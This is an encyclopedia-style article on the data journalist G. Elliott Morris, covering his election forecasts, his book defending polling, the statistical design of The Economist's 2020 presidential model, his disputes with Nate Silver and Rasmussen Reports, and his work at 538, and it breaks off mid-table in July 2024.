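# G. Elliott Morris: Polling and Election Forecasting at The Economist, 538 and Strength In Numbers

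## Morris's career and his case for polls

G. Elliott Morris is an American data journalist who forecasts elections, writes about public opinion and runs his own polls. He graduated from the University of Texas at Austin in 2018 and spent the next five years at The Economist. According to his *Media Kit*, he was the lead developer of the paper's election models, including those for US presidential races. His book defending polling, *Strength in Numbers*, came out in July 2022. In May 2023 ABC News named him to succeed Nate Silver, the founder of the polling and forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. Morris led the site, later called 538, until ABC closed it in March 2025. He now writes a Substack newsletter, also called *Strength In Numbers*, and helps run FiftyPlusOne, a website of polling averages and election forecasts.

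### The student forecaster

Morris studied government and history at university and took little interest in elections until his second year, when he enrolled in a class on the American presidency taught by the political scientist Christopher Wlezien. Wlezien introduced students to the Iowa Electronic Market, a site where people bet on politics for academic research. Within months Morris was doing paid research for his professors, as he recalled in the University of Texas at Austin's *The Numbers Guy* (2023). He also reverse-engineered FiveThirtyEight's forecasting model in his spare time to learn programming, he said in a 2023 talk, *Taking the pulse of 'the pulse of democracy'*.

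His first presidential forecast put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning in 2016 at almost 85%. The Daily Texan, the student newspaper where he was a columnist, described the method on election day. The model averaged the polls in each state and adjusted those averages for daily movement in national polls. Where a state had no polls, it used fundamentals, which are non-poll predictors such as economic growth, presidential approval and incumbency. It then simulated the election 20,000 times with random national and regional errors. Clinton lost, and Morris later called the model "just as wrong as everyone else's". One result cannot refute an 85% forecast, since a candidate with a 15% chance wins about one time in seven. Forecast percentages can be tested only over many races, by checking whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, a property statisticians call calibration.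 Morris looked for more races and published forecasts for elections in Britain and France. Staff at The Economist saw them and invited him to an interview.

By then he was also forecasting the 2018 elections to the House of Representatives on his blog, The Crosstab. He adapted a method from Wlezien and two other political scientists, Bafumi, Erikson and Wlezien (2018), who had missed the 2006 result by only two seats and the 2014 result by one, but had understated the Republican gain of 2010 by about ten. Morris set out his own version in Sabato's Crystal Ball (2018), the University of Virginia's election newsletter. It had four stages:

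1. Measure the national mood from two sources: polls asking which party people would support for the House, and the average swing toward Democrats in special elections since 2016.
2. Project the national vote in November, using the same two measures at the same point in every cycle back to 1992. In June this projection had a margin of error of about six points.
3. Estimate each district from its past presidential vote (75% weight on 2016, 25% on 2012), its last House result, and facts about the candidates such as incumbency. Then shift every district by the projected national swing.
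4. Simulate 50,000 elections. Each trial adds one random national error to all 435 seats, plus district errors that are correlated, so that similar districts tend to miss together.

The Democrats' win probability was the share of trials in which they won at least 218 seats. The shared errors in the last stage matter because independent errors would mostly cancel out across the 435 districts, making the forecast look far more certain than it should.

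On June 7 the model gave Democrats close to a 60% chance of a House majority. Morris also ran the Crystal Ball's own seat ratings, which were based on analysts' judgment, through the same simulation and got about 40%. On September 17, Finnigan (2018) collected the public forecasts in *Forecaster and model assessments of the House and Senate*. The Crosstab gave Democrats a 77% chance and 234 seats, one fewer than the 235 they won. FiveThirtyEight gave them 81.9% and 233 seats, and The Economist gave them 71% and 224.

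Missing by one seat was impressive but also partly luck, given how much the national projection could err. Calling the majority was easier than getting the count right. After the election, Morris told The MidPod's *Episode 75.G. Elliott Morris, the Economist* (2018) that Donald Trump's 42% approval rating alone would have predicted a Democratic gain of 29 or 30 seats, more than the 23 the party needed for a majority. He also said that "our modeling" had the Republican in South Carolina's 1st district winning by about 10 points, but she lost by about one and a half. He attributed the error to the quality of the candidates. He had flagged this weakness in the model in June, when a rerun on the 2016 elections made its largest error in an Arizona district with a scandal-hit Republican.

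That rerun is a better guide to the method than the single night in November, though Morris did it with the 2016 results already known. He reported 98.7% accuracy across 384 districts, but most House seats are safe, which raises any such figure. The five misses were among 48 seats that the model had rated as leaning or likely for one party, so it called about nine in ten of those correctly. Those ratings stood for win probabilities between 60% and 95%, so this is a good result, and if anything the probabilities were a little too low.

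### What can go wrong in a poll

Faults in the polls carry over into forecasts of this kind. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University who later worked with Morris on The Economist's 2020 forecast, ranks sampling error as the least important of these faults in *Failure and Success in Political Polling and Election Forecasting* (2021). Sampling error is the chance difference between a random sample and the population it represents, just as 1,000 flips of a fair coin might give 490 heads, or 515. If a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen people back a candidate, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 3 points when *p* is 50% and *n* is 1,000. That margin applies to one candidate's share. In a two-way race, the margin on the lead is twice as large, because whatever one candidate gains the other loses.

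Nonresponse error is more troublesome. It arises because the people who answer a poll differ from those who do not, and response rates are typically under 10%. Suppose voters are split evenly, but 5% of Democratic voters answer and only 4.5% of Republican voters do. The sample would be about 52.6% Democratic and 47.4% Republican, a false Democratic lead of about five points. Interviewing ten times as many people would produce the same false lead with a smaller stated margin of error.

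Pollsters respond by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on known traits. If college graduates make up 40% of voters but 50% of respondents, each graduate counts as 0.8 of a person and everyone else as 1.2. Weighting by education doesn't correct the error that arises when Republicans answer less often than Democrats with the same education. Gelman thinks something like this happened in 2020, when polls that had adjusted for education and even party still missed. Large weights can also make results unstable. In a 2016 tracking poll that Morris discusses in his book, one young black man counted 30 times as much as the usual respondent, and the results shifted sharply when he switched from Trump to Clinton.

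A house effect is one pollster's consistent lean relative to other pollsters. A polling average combines many polls into an estimate of current opinion, usually after correcting for house effects. Averaging reduces random errors, but it cannot remove an error that most pollsters share. Correcting for house effects doesn't remove it either, because house effects only compare pollsters with each other.

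Multilevel regression and poststratification, or MRP, is a more elaborate way to adjust a survey, and it can produce estimates for places where the survey reached hardly anyone. Gelman's example divides Americans by 4 age groups, 2 sexes, 4 ethnic groups, 5 education levels and 50 states, which makes 8,000 cells. Even a survey of 20,000 people averages only 2.5 respondents per cell, and many cells have two people or fewer.

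The first step, the regression, therefore estimates opinion in each cell partly from similar cells. If a cell contains two people who both back Trump, the model does not conclude that everyone like them does. It takes something close to a weighted average of the cell's own answers and a prediction based on people of similar age, education and region, and the cell's own answers count for more as respondents accumulate. Voters in Wyoming thus borrow from voters in other conservative western states. The second step, poststratification, adds the cells back together in proportion to their real size. In this example each state has 160 cells, and the estimate for Nevada is

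Nevada = Σ(*N* × *θ*) / Σ*N*,

where *N* is the number of people in a cell according to the census and *θ* is the estimated support there. For an election forecast, *N* becomes the number expected to vote.

Borrowing from similar states goes wrong when their polls err in the same direction. MRP also corrects only for traits included in the model. Gelman suggests this is one reason survey adjustment worked better for British parliamentary elections, where the previous vote is a good baseline, than for the Brexit referendum, which cut across party lines.

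### The argument of *Strength in Numbers*

Morris wrote *Strength in Numbers* after two presidential elections in which polls had overstated support for the Democrat. His summary of the book starts with what he considers a misunderstanding, that polls exist to pick winners. A poll estimates some quantity in a population, the way a cook judges a pot of soup from a spoonful. He compares the American public to a minestrone, where the spoon has to catch some of every ingredient.

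The case for polls in a democracy comes from a line of thinkers that includes James Bryce, the British politician who wrote in 1888 about the difficulty of knowing what Americans thought, and George Gallup, who believed he had solved that problem. Elections are rare and reveal little about what voters think of particular policies. Polls let officials learn what people want between elections, and Morris's history has many examples of politicians using them this way. Emil Hurja, an adviser to Franklin Roosevelt, corrected polls for their past biases, much as forecasters now correct for house effects. He predicted that Roosevelt would win by 7.5 million votes in 1932, and the margin was 7.1 million. Later he used polls to tell the president that angry speeches were losing him support. Morris also credits polling with some part in Richard Nixon's Clean Air Act and Joe Biden's pandemic stimulus.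 These examples show that politicians read polls, but they are weaker evidence that the public got its way, since a politician can use a poll to choose a policy or merely to choose how to promote one.

Morris argues that polls have become more accurate. Gallup's first presidential poll, in 1936, missed Roosevelt's margin by 12 points. The average miss since then is about 3 points, and national polls in 2016 were off by about 2. But in 2020, polls had Biden ahead by 8 points and he won by a little over 4. An average of absolute errors also does not show that the polls missed in the same direction in 2016 and 2020. Morris attributes both misses to Republicans who were less likely to take polls, and he concedes in the book that surveys have underestimated conservative attitudes for twenty years.

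Morris advises readers to double the stated margin of error, because it covers only sampling error. A result of 50% with a 3-point margin would then mean anything from 44% to 56%. Gelman's estimate that the other errors are about as large as sampling error gives the rule some support. Doubling is on the cautious side, though, because two independent errors of equal size combine to about 1.4 times either one. The Cook Political Report quotes the book's description of surveys as "less like pulse oximeters and more like a cracked mirror". Morris's first reform for pollsters is to "abandon polls fielded entirely by phone" and add people reached online or by text message. He also wants forecasters to allow more for biases that polls share, the pollsters' professional association to act against low-quality work, more interest groups to press the public's views on government, and journalists to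 treat single polls with suspicion.

Reviewers disagreed about how much this settles. Lipsey recommended the book in *A lucid defence of the importance of political polling*, especially its account of how pollsters adjust their methods. Michael Barone, a Democratic pollster turned conservative columnist, was less enthusiastic in the Washington Free Beacon's *Political Weights and Polling Measures*. He agreed that polls add to useful knowledge, but found the book's history weak and marked by "sentimental populism". He also noted that Morris tells pollsters to stop predicting outcomes, which is what most people want election polls for. Yet Morris also writes that informed readers consult FiveThirtyEight to learn who will win.

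### Whether polls manufacture opinion

In the most hostile review, published in The New York Review of Books in September 2024, Samuel Earle attacked the premise that "public opinion" has a coherent existence outside the surveys that claim to measure it. He argued that pollsters ask about matters people have never considered, get answers anyway, and report the percentages as the country's view. His best evidence is a set of experiments. In 1980 researchers asked people whether the government should repeal the nonexistent "1975 Public Affairs Act", and a third gave an opinion. The Washington Post repeated the exercise in 1995 with similar results, and found that a follow-up question drew an opinion from another tenth. When respondents were told that Clinton or the Republicans favoured repeal, over half gave an opinion.

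Political scientists have an answer to part of this, which Althaus discusses in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*. They argue that individuals' erratic answers offset one another, so collective opinion can be stable and meaningful even when many single answers are not. The argument holds for random noise, which averages out much as sampling error shrinks in a larger sample. It fails when something pushes the answers in one direction, as a party label in the question does.

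Election results show whether a pollster found a representative sample and estimated turnout well, but no comparable check exists for a poll question about a bill. The record since 1936 that Morris relies on therefore supports his claim about sampling but gives little evidence about whether respondents had an answer before the interviewer called. Lipsey, though friendly, raised a similar difficulty. One British poll found a large majority behind striking railway workers and another found a near-even split, and he wondered which of them politicians should treat as the people's will.

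Earle still claims too much. Two thirds of the people in the 1980 experiment declined to invent an opinion, and on familiar questions a poll can identify the majority view despite a good deal of error. Gelman cites a poll in which two thirds of Americans supported legal marijuana, which would still be a clear majority if the true figure were 60% or 70%. A pollster can also ask first whether respondents have thought about the subject, as the sociologist Leo Bogart urged in 1972. Earle replies that extra questions cost money and that firms prefer a public with opinions on everything. He is right that Morris's book neglects the business of polling, including pollsters' reasons to overstate what they know. Morris does acknowledge that the quality of public opinion varies by issue. His case for polls would be easier to defend if he limited it to issues people know about, rather than claiming that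 polls reveal "the will of the people".

Morris's case remains strong when polls are compared with the alternatives. Without them, politicians would infer public opinion from donors, lobbyists, crowds and whoever writes to them, and Morris values surveys as a counterweight to the influence of money. A survey can give a poor respondent the same weight as a rich one. But this advantage depends on people answering, and Barone's strongest point is that many Trump voters distrust the media that commission polls and refuse to take part. Pollsters can give other respondents more weight to compensate, but they still don't know how the people who refused would have answered.

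## The Economist's 2020 presidential forecast

The Economist launched its first statistical forecast of an American presidential election in June 2020. Morris began the project and asked Gelman and Merlin Heidemanns, a political scientist at Columbia, to help him build the model. The forecast was online by June 11, when FlowingData (2020), a site about data graphics, linked to it and its public code. Its charts went back to the start of March. In its first week, the model gave Joe Biden an 83% chance of beating Donald Trump and predicted he would win 53.5% of the vote and 329 electoral votes (270 are needed to win), according to MediaPost's *'The Economist' Launches First Presidential Forecast, Predicts Biden Win*. The Economist's editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, told Marketplace (2020) that she saw its election models as a counterweight to reporters' cognitive biases.

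The model used shares of the two-party vote, which excludes minor candidates, so a one-point error in a candidate's share produces a two-point error in the margin.

### How the model worked

The model is Bayesian, meaning it starts with a prediction, called a prior, and revises it as evidence arrives. The prior came from fundamentals and the evidence from polls. The method extends one by the political scientist Drew Linzer. Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris (2020) explain it in words in *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election* and give the main equations in *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the US Presidential Election*, published that October.

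**The prior.** The national prediction used an index of eight economic measures, the president's approval rating, whether the president was running again, and the share of swing voters in the electorate. The effect of economic growth could vary with the last two. Morris (2020), in *Innovations in poll aggregation and election forecasting*, reported a typical error of 2.6 points in share when he predicted each election since 1948 from the others. That is about 5 points in margin, so the fundamentals could not call a close race on their own. A second model predicted how far each state would lean from the national result, based mainly on its lean in the previous two elections. Together they gave a prediction for every state on election day:

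μ[T] ~ MVN(f, C)

Here T is election day and μ[T] is a list of 51 numbers, Biden's true support in each state and the District of Columbia. f lists the fundamentals predictions. C is a table of how uncertain each prediction is and how strongly the errors in different states are correlated. MVN stands for multivariate normal, a bell curve for many linked quantities. This notation follows Han, Gelman and Vehtari (2025), who studied the model's 2024 successor in *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling*.

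The model measures support on the logit scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is a vote share. A share of 50% becomes 0 and a share of 54% becomes 0.16. The conversion keeps every estimate between 0% and 100%. When a race is nearly even, a change of 0.04 on this scale is about 1 percentage point of vote share.

**Opinion between polls.** Most states go days or weeks without a poll. The model fills the gaps with a random walk, in which each day's opinion differs from the next day's by a small random step:

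μ[t] ~ MVN(μ[t+1], Σ)

The random walk runs backward from election day, and the covariance matrix Σ sets the size of its steps and how closely states move together. Heidemanns and his co-authors built the correlations between states from past results and traits such as education. They set negative correlations to zero, then added a constant to all of them. Because the states are correlated, a poll in Minnesota also shifts the estimate for Wisconsin.

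Older polls count for less because random steps accumulate. The uncertainty these steps add grows with the square root of the number of days left, so it is five times as large 100 days before the election as 4 days before. The forecast stayed close to the fundamentals in June but relied mostly on polls by November.

**What a poll measures.** Suppose y of the n people in a state poll who choose a major-party candidate choose Biden. Then

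y ~ Binomial(n, θ), where logit(θ) = μ[s,t] + α + ζ + ξ[s]

The first part describes ordinary sampling error: n people each have a chance θ of choosing Biden. The second part allows θ to differ from μ[s,t], the true support in state s on day t. The term ζ is extra random error in a single poll, ξ[s] is an error shared by all the polls in a state, and α collects the biases that the model tries to estimate:

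α = house effect + population effect + mode effect + z × ε[t]

The population effect accounts for differences between polls of likely voters and polls of all adults, and the mode effect accounts for differences between telephone and online polls. If true support is 52% and a pollster's house effect is 0.04, its polls should show about 53%, and the model subtracts the extra point. For a national poll, the model replaces μ[s,t] and ξ[s] with their weighted averages across all the states.

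The last term in α accounts for partisan nonresponse. When a candidate has a good week, their supporters become more willing to answer polls, and this change in who responds can look like a change in opinion. The indicator z is 0 for pollsters that correct for this by weighting on party or past vote, and 1 for the others. The bias ε[t] changes gradually from day to day, and the model estimates it from the gap between the two groups of polls.

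**Shared polling errors.** The polling-error terms ξ[s] are correlated across states, so the simulations include elections in which polls miss in the same direction almost everywhere. Their average is zero, so the model allowed for a shared error without predicting which party it would favour. It also had little means of detecting one, because μ[s,t] and ξ[s] enter the equation as a sum. If every poll overstates Biden's support by 2 points, the results look the same as if he were 2 points more popular. Only the prior could help distinguish these cases, and in 2020 the fundamentals also put Biden at about 54%.

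The computer then drew 20,000 possible elections from the model, gave each state's electoral votes to its winner, and counted how often each candidate reached 270. It treated Maine and Nebraska as winner-take-all, although they split their votes, so the total could be off by one.

The model did not use MRP. It took the pollsters' published results as they were, with error terms to account for what the pollsters had failed to correct. To check whether state polls affected the forecast, the team added 4 points to Biden's share in every Pennsylvania poll and ran the model again. The team reported in *Concerns with our Economist election forecast*, a post on Gelman's blog, that his estimate there rose by about 3 points. A rise smaller than 4 points is sensible, since all the polls in a state can be wrong together. Yet estimates from state polls alone, national polls alone and both together hardly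 differed, and the team acknowledged in the post that it did not fully understand why.

### From vote share to win probability

A 54% share of the vote is a comfortable win, while a 54% chance of winning is close to a coin flip. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020), in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, a group that included Morris and his former professor Wlezien, show how one number turns into the other. Because of the way Biden's votes were spread across states, they assume he needed 51.7% of the national two-party vote to win the electoral college. If the forecast is 54% with a standard deviation of 2 points, then

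chance of winning = Φ((54 − 51.7) / 2) = Φ(1.15) ≈ 87%

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. If the predicted share falls to 53.5%, the result is Φ(0.9), or about 82%. Half a point of vote share, far less than any poll can measure, changes the win probability by about 6 points. A headline that Biden's chances had slipped from 87% to 86% would reflect a change of about a tenth of a point in share. Gelman and colleagues conclude that even the last whole digit of a win probability carries no information.

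### The dispute with Nate Silver

In September 2020 The Economist gave Biden an 87% chance of winning and Silver's FiveThirtyEight gave him 71%. Their vote forecasts were much closer. The Economist expected him to get 54%, with a standard error of 2 points, and FiveThirtyEight expected roughly 53%, with a standard error of 3. Under the formula above, lowering The Economist's vote forecast to 53% reduces Biden's chance from 87% to 74%. Keeping the forecast at 54% but widening the standard error to 3 points reduces it to 78%, and making both changes reduces it to 67%. The difference in Biden's expected vote share therefore contributed at least as much to the gap as the difference in uncertainty, though the forecasters argued mostly about uncertainty.

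Morris's and Silver's forecasts gave Biden different leads largely because their priors differed. Morris's fundamentals put Biden ahead by 6 or 7 points, while Silver's were much closer to even. Morris objected that Silver had left out presidential approval and had used elections from the 1800s to get more data.

Silver defended wide ranges, writing that it was right to make "fairly conservative choices especially when it comes to the tails", meaning the most unlikely outcomes, and that FiveThirtyEight's record justified this because "our 20%s really mean 20%". Gelman and colleagues answered that a deliberately cautious forecast should be underconfident, and that FiveThirtyEight's own figures suggested it was. Events it had given a 20% chance happened 14% of the time, and events at 80% happened 88% of the time, though they acknowledged that these figures came from only a few election years.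 They also suggested a motive for caution, since a forecaster who leaves the underdog a fair chance is hard to blame for an upset. But they listed incentives for overconfidence too, such as the attention that bold predictions attract, so motives don't settle which forecast was better.

Their better argument concerned individual states. FiveThirtyEight's 95% interval for Biden's share in Florida was 42% to 60%, compared with about 47% to 58% in The Economist's model. A 42% share would have meant a Trump landslide in a swing state where polls had Biden at 52%. FiveThirtyEight also gave Trump a 30% chance of losing the election if he won California, though a Republican who won California would almost certainly be winning nearly everywhere.

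Gelman and colleagues traced both oddities to between-state correlations that were too low. Independent errors mostly cancel out in the total, as with the districts in Morris's House model, so a forecaster who sets the correlations too low has to exaggerate the uncertainty in each state to keep the national range wide enough. For example, with 50 equal states and a desired national standard deviation of 3 points, each state needs a standard deviation of about 3.3 points if the correlation between states is 0.8, and 4.7 points if it is 0.4.

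Silver's approach did leave room for surprises that Morris's nearly ruled out. Late in the campaign, FiveThirtyEight gave Biden a 6% chance in South Dakota, where it had few polls and rated most of them poorly. The Economist gave him less than 1%, based on one poll, the state's past voting and the national polls. The Economist's figure is easier to defend for South Dakota, but a model that ties states so firmly to their past voting would be slow to reflect a realignment.

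The Economist's model also had faults. A few weeks after the launch, it put Biden's chance of winning the popular vote at 99%, which its makers found implausible. They fixed some bugs and raised the correlations between states, but the figure fell only to 98%. Gelman and colleagues also acknowledge that the model used current economic conditions and approval ratings without allowing for how they might change by November. This weakness supports Silver's caution, since a model that allowed for such changes would, early in the campaign, have given Biden a lower chance of winning.

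### Morris's check of the intervals

In October a reader using the name fogpine questioned the model's extreme probabilities. Morris refitted the model to the 2008, 2012 and 2016 elections and compared its state forecasts with the results. If the model's 95% intervals were accurate, seven or eight of the 150 state results should have fallen outside them, but almost 15 did (nearly 10%), according to *Calibration problem in tails of our election forecast* on Gelman's blog. The errors ran in both directions and occurred in different years, so a polling failure in a single election could not explain them. Three results were so far from the forecasts that a miss of that size should occur only about once in 6,000 predictions.

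The team had overlooked the problem because they had been checking swing states and the national total, while the worst misses were in states like Hawaii and Wyoming. They decided not to change the model before November because they thought the national forecast would barely move. The reader then found mistakes in the published code, including a wrong divisor that appeared in several places. Morris replied that he had at some point been exporting 90% intervals where he meant 95%. He corrected the code and said he was fairly sure the published charts were right, because they used a separate calculation.

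Before the election the team partly changed their minds about the tails. The model then gave Biden a 95% chance of winning the electoral college and more than a 99% chance of winning the popular vote, and a tied popular vote was about three standard deviations from the forecast. The chance of a result that far below the forecast is about 0.1% under the bell curve the model used, but 2% under a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a similar curve with fatter tails. The choice had made little difference when Biden's chance was 85%, but it mattered more as the figure approached 100%. The *Concerns* post says the team should have chosen the fatter tails. It also questions why intervals for rarely polled states were almost as narrow as those for Florida and Pennsylvania.

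### The result

On election eve, The Economist gave Biden a 97% chance of winning and a 95% range of 259 to 415 electoral votes. Gelman gives the 95% range for Biden's share of the popular vote as 51.5% to 57.3%. Biden won 306 electoral votes and about 52% of the two-party vote, both toward the lower end of those ranges.

The forecast was less accurate at the state level. It gave Biden 54% of the vote in Michigan and Wisconsin, and Gelman puts the result at 51% in each, though Biden's 0.6-point margin in Wisconsin means his share there was nearer 50.3%. After the election, Gelman and Morris calculated from nearly complete counts that the state forecasts had missed by an average of about 2.5 points in vote share, a figure they reported in *Comparing election outcomes to our forecast and to the previous election*.

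That figure is an error in vote share, so it can look better than it was beside the errors in margin that Lambert (2020) reports in *The 2020 election's polling errors are eerily similar to four years ago*. Across 14 battleground states, his Fortune article finds that The Economist was off by an average of 4.5 points and FiveThirtyEight by 4.1. RealClearPolitics, which publishes simple polling averages, was off by only 2.9. The Economist's 4.5 points in margin is about 2.3 points in share, in line with its own figure for all states. Trump did better than forecast in almost all the battlegrounds, so these comparisons amount to little more than one test. A forecaster who had started out less favourable to Biden would have beaten the others in most of the 14 states at once.

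Gelman and Morris wrote that "our forecast failed (in some part)" because it widened its intervals to allow for polling errors but did not correct for them. They attributed the good coverage of the state intervals to luck, because many states would have fallen outside them if Biden had done slightly worse. They also found that adding 2 points to Clinton's 2016 share in every state would have predicted the results about as well as all their analysis of polls. A forecaster could not have known in advance that 2 was the right number, but the comparison suggests that state polls added little to what the previous election had shown about how states differ.

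In *Are polls overestimating the Democrats again?* (2020), a newsletter sent the week the forecast launched, Morris compared state polling estimates with an earlier set based on MRP. The polls looked too Democratic in Michigan and Ohio but too Republican in Wisconsin, Texas, Arizona and Georgia. He concluded that there was no systematic bias but warned that one could still appear. Wisconsin became one of the year's worst misses. The MRP estimates also relied on surveys, so they could not reveal the problem if those surveys were missing the same kinds of people.

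Whether 97% was too high depends on how unusual the polling error was. The team had allowed for errors of up to about 3 points of vote share in either direction, and the national error was about 2. Biden still won, but he carried Wisconsin by only 0.6 points and Pennsylvania by 1.2, and he would have lost if the polls had been off by even 1 point more. Since polls had missed in the same direction in 2016, a 3% chance for Trump looks too low, though not unreasonably so.

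### Why the forecasts are so hard to test

Presidential elections are too rare to provide the long record of forecasts needed to decide between Morris and Silver. Gelman and colleagues imagine ten independent events, each given a 70% chance. The share that happens has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 14 points, so anything from five to nine successes would fit a well-calibrated forecast. Ten presidential elections take 40 years, and an outcome expected in one election in 20 would occur about once in 80 years.

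In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (2024), Grimmer, Knox and Westwood calculated how long it would take to test forecasters properly. A forecaster who calls 75% of elections correctly would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than someone flipping a coin. Distinguishing a perfectly calibrated forecaster with 89% accuracy from a rival with 85% would take 2,588 years.

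State results help less than their number suggests, because states err together. If σ² is the variance of a single prediction's error, ρ the correlation between errors in the same year, N the number of states and T the number of elections, then the variance of a forecaster's measured accuracy is

σ²(1 − ρ)/(N × T) + σ²ρ/T

Adding states shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. With 50 states and a correlation of 0.5, one election provides about as much information as two independent results.

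These waiting times apply when forecasts are judged only by who won, which discards much of the evidence. Comparing a forecast of 54% with a result of 52% provides more information than knowing the call was correct, which is partly why Gelman and colleagues recommend predicting vote shares. Morris's October check also found a fault using only three past elections, because the errors were large and scattered. Tests like that can expose intervals that are badly wrong in individual states, but they can't determine whether Biden's chance was 97% or the 89% that FiveThirtyEight gave him at the end. The Economist did better in 2020 on a standard score for probabilities, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, because Biden won and it had been more confident, but FiveThirtyEight did better on Lambert's battleground margins. Grimmer and colleagues found that forecasts based only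 on fundamentals did better on average than poll-based ones in both 2016 and 2020, but they caution that two elections are too few to tell whether that was luck.

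## Running 538 for ABC News, 2023 to 2025

ABC News needed a new forecaster in 2023 because Silver was leaving FiveThirtyEight and taking his election models with him. Disney, ABC's parent company, was cutting jobs, and in April Silver said he expected to leave when his contract ended that summer. Nieman Lab's *Disney is shrinking FiveThirtyEight, and Nate Silver (and his models) are leaving* (2023) quotes him as saying that ABC had "limited rights to some models", but "not the core election forecast stuff". Silver explained in *Polling averages shouldn't be political litmus tests* that Disney had bought the site's name but only licensed the models.

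ABC named Morris as Silver's successor in May, with the title of editorial director of data analytics, and he started on June 26. He was to lead data journalism for the whole news division and build "a full suite of poll-aggregation and election-forecasting models", according to a note to staff quoted by Adweek. Morris expected the site's "core mission to stay basically the same", he said in Barrett Media's *ABC News Hires G. Elliott Morris to Lead FiveThirtyEight* (2023). But ABC published Morris's new forecasting model under the FiveThirtyEight name, which it shortened to 538 that September, while Silver kept running his old model, almost unaltered, in his newsletter Silver Bulletin.

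### Rating the pollsters

In January 2024 Morris replaced the site's pollster ratings, which help determine how much each poll counts in its averages and forecasts. The new ratings gave 540 firms between 0.5 and 3 stars, based on their past accuracy and how much they disclosed about their methods.

The accuracy score, called POLLSCORE, compares a firm's record with what an ordinary pollster would have achieved in the same races. It counts both error, the average size of a firm's misses, and bias, how far those misses favor one party on average. 538's *What are the best pollsters in America?* (2024) illustrates the difference with the 2020 election, which Biden won by 4 points. A pollster that had him ahead by 6, 7 and 8 points has an error of 3 and a bias of 3. One that had him ahead by 8 and 12 and behind by 2 has an error of 6, but its misses partly cancel, so its bias is only 2. Morris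 counted bias separately because averaging many polls does not remove it.

538 gave each poll up to 10 transparency points for disclosures such as its question wording. Morris argued that openness helps predict accuracy. Firms that shared their data with the Roper Center, a polling archive, or belonged to the pollsters' association's transparency programme had been about 2.3 points more accurate than the average pollster in 2000 and 1.8 points more accurate in 2022. But 538 sorted the firms by their status in December 2023, so the figure for 2000 is weak evidence that anyone could have used openness to pick good pollsters at the time.

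Morris also recalculated the ratings 1,000 times, each time using a random subset of every firm's polls. Many firms' ranks changed a lot, and he told readers to ignore small differences.

### The dispute with Rasmussen Reports

Three days after Morris started, Rasmussen Reports, a polling firm whose results had leaned Republican for years, published an email from him under the headline *ABC News: 'Answer Our Questions -- Or Else!'* Morris called the email a final notice. If the firm didn't respond by the end of June 30, he wrote, 538 would drop it from its polls page, forecasts, pollster ratings and past averages.

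Morris first asked about Rasmussen's links to Fox News and to the podcast of Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and whether such outlets suggested poll questions in return for coverage. He also asked whether the firm trusted its own survey over the certified result of Arizona's 2022 election for governor. He then asked where the firm's phone numbers came from, who ran its online panel, which traits it used for weighting, and how it made up for not calling cell phones.

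Rasmussen did not answer. Its pollster Mark Mitchell told the Washington Examiner (2023) that the threat had "all the hallmarks of left-wing cancellation". Silver, who disliked both sides, called the questions about media ties a political litmus test. He wrote that Rasmussen's accuracy was about average and that a forecaster could correct for its Republican lean as a house effect. He objected to removing old polls because doing so would alter the historical record and make models tested on the cleaned-up data look better than they were. He also thought Morris was making up standards for one firm.

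Morris replied on Twitter that detailed questions about methods were standard practice and linked to the list CNN sends pollsters. Gelman quoted the reply in *What data to include in an analysis?* and noted that FiveThirtyEight's rules under Silver had already required pollsters to answer basic questions about their methods, weighting and funding. Gelman agreed with Silver that appearing on Fox News proves nothing, but thought promoting false claims about elections was a fair reason to doubt a pollster. A house-effect correction also requires a pollster's bias to be consistent, which nobody can assume if the firm is manipulating its results.

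Morris had good grounds under the existing rule to ask Rasmussen about its methods. But he began by asking about the firm's political connections, which made it easy to portray the inquiry as partisan. 538 dropped Rasmussen from its averages and forecasts in March 2024.

### How the 2024 forecast combined polls and fundamentals

538 launched its presidential forecast on June 11, 2024, with Biden and Trump tied. The forecast extended the method Morris had used at The Economist in 2020, again with fundamentals as the prior. He fixed two weaknesses of the earlier model by using a fat-tailed distribution for polling errors and splitting the electoral votes of Maine and Nebraska by district.

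The fundamentals combined 11 economic indicators with presidential approval, incumbency, candidates' home states and each state's past vote. The economy and approval counted for less in elections after 1996, because polarised voters respond less to either.

When two estimates disagree, a standard way to combine them is to weight each by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its error:

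weight on fundamentals = (1/σ<sub>F</sub>²) / (1/σ<sub>F</sub>² + 1/σ<sub>P</sub>²)

Here σ<sub>F</sub> is the typical error of the fundamentals and σ<sub>P</sub> that of the polls. In an invented example, if the fundamentals have an error of 3 points and summer polls one of 5, the fundamentals receive (1/9) / (1/9 + 1/25), or about 74% of the weight. If the fundamentals put Biden ahead by 3 and the polls put Trump ahead by 2, the combined forecast is Biden by 1.7. By autumn, less can change before the vote, so the polls' error might fall to 2 points. The fundamentals would then receive only 31% of the weight, and the same two inputs would give Trump a lead of about half a point.

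The real inputs were much less certain. In its June methodology, 538 estimated that the fundamentals would miss the margin in an average state by 6.5 points. Based on elections since 1948, it estimated that the polling margin would move by about 9 points between launch and November, and that the final polls would miss by nearly 4 more. With those figures, precision weighting gives the fundamentals roughly two thirds of the weight in June, so relying on them early was not unreasonable in itself.

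### The forecast after the June debate

Biden debated Trump on June 27 and did badly. Over the next three weeks, 538's national polling average moved 2 points toward Trump, yet its forecast of Biden's chance of winning rose, reaching 53% by July 18. Silver gave him 28%, and The Economist, whose model Gelman still worked on, gave him 25%. Tani (2024), in *The only place Biden is winning*, reported that Biden's allies, including his former chief of staff Ron Klain, were citing 538 as a reason for him to stay in the race.

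In *Why I don't buy 538's new election model*, Silver acknowledged that he sold a competing forecast and was "not a fan" of Morris. His main evidence against the model was 538's own charts, which are the source of the national and Wisconsin figures below. Morris later published the Pennsylvania figures.

| July 2024 | Polls | Fundamentals | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| National | Trump +1.9 | Biden +3.3 | Biden +2.6 |
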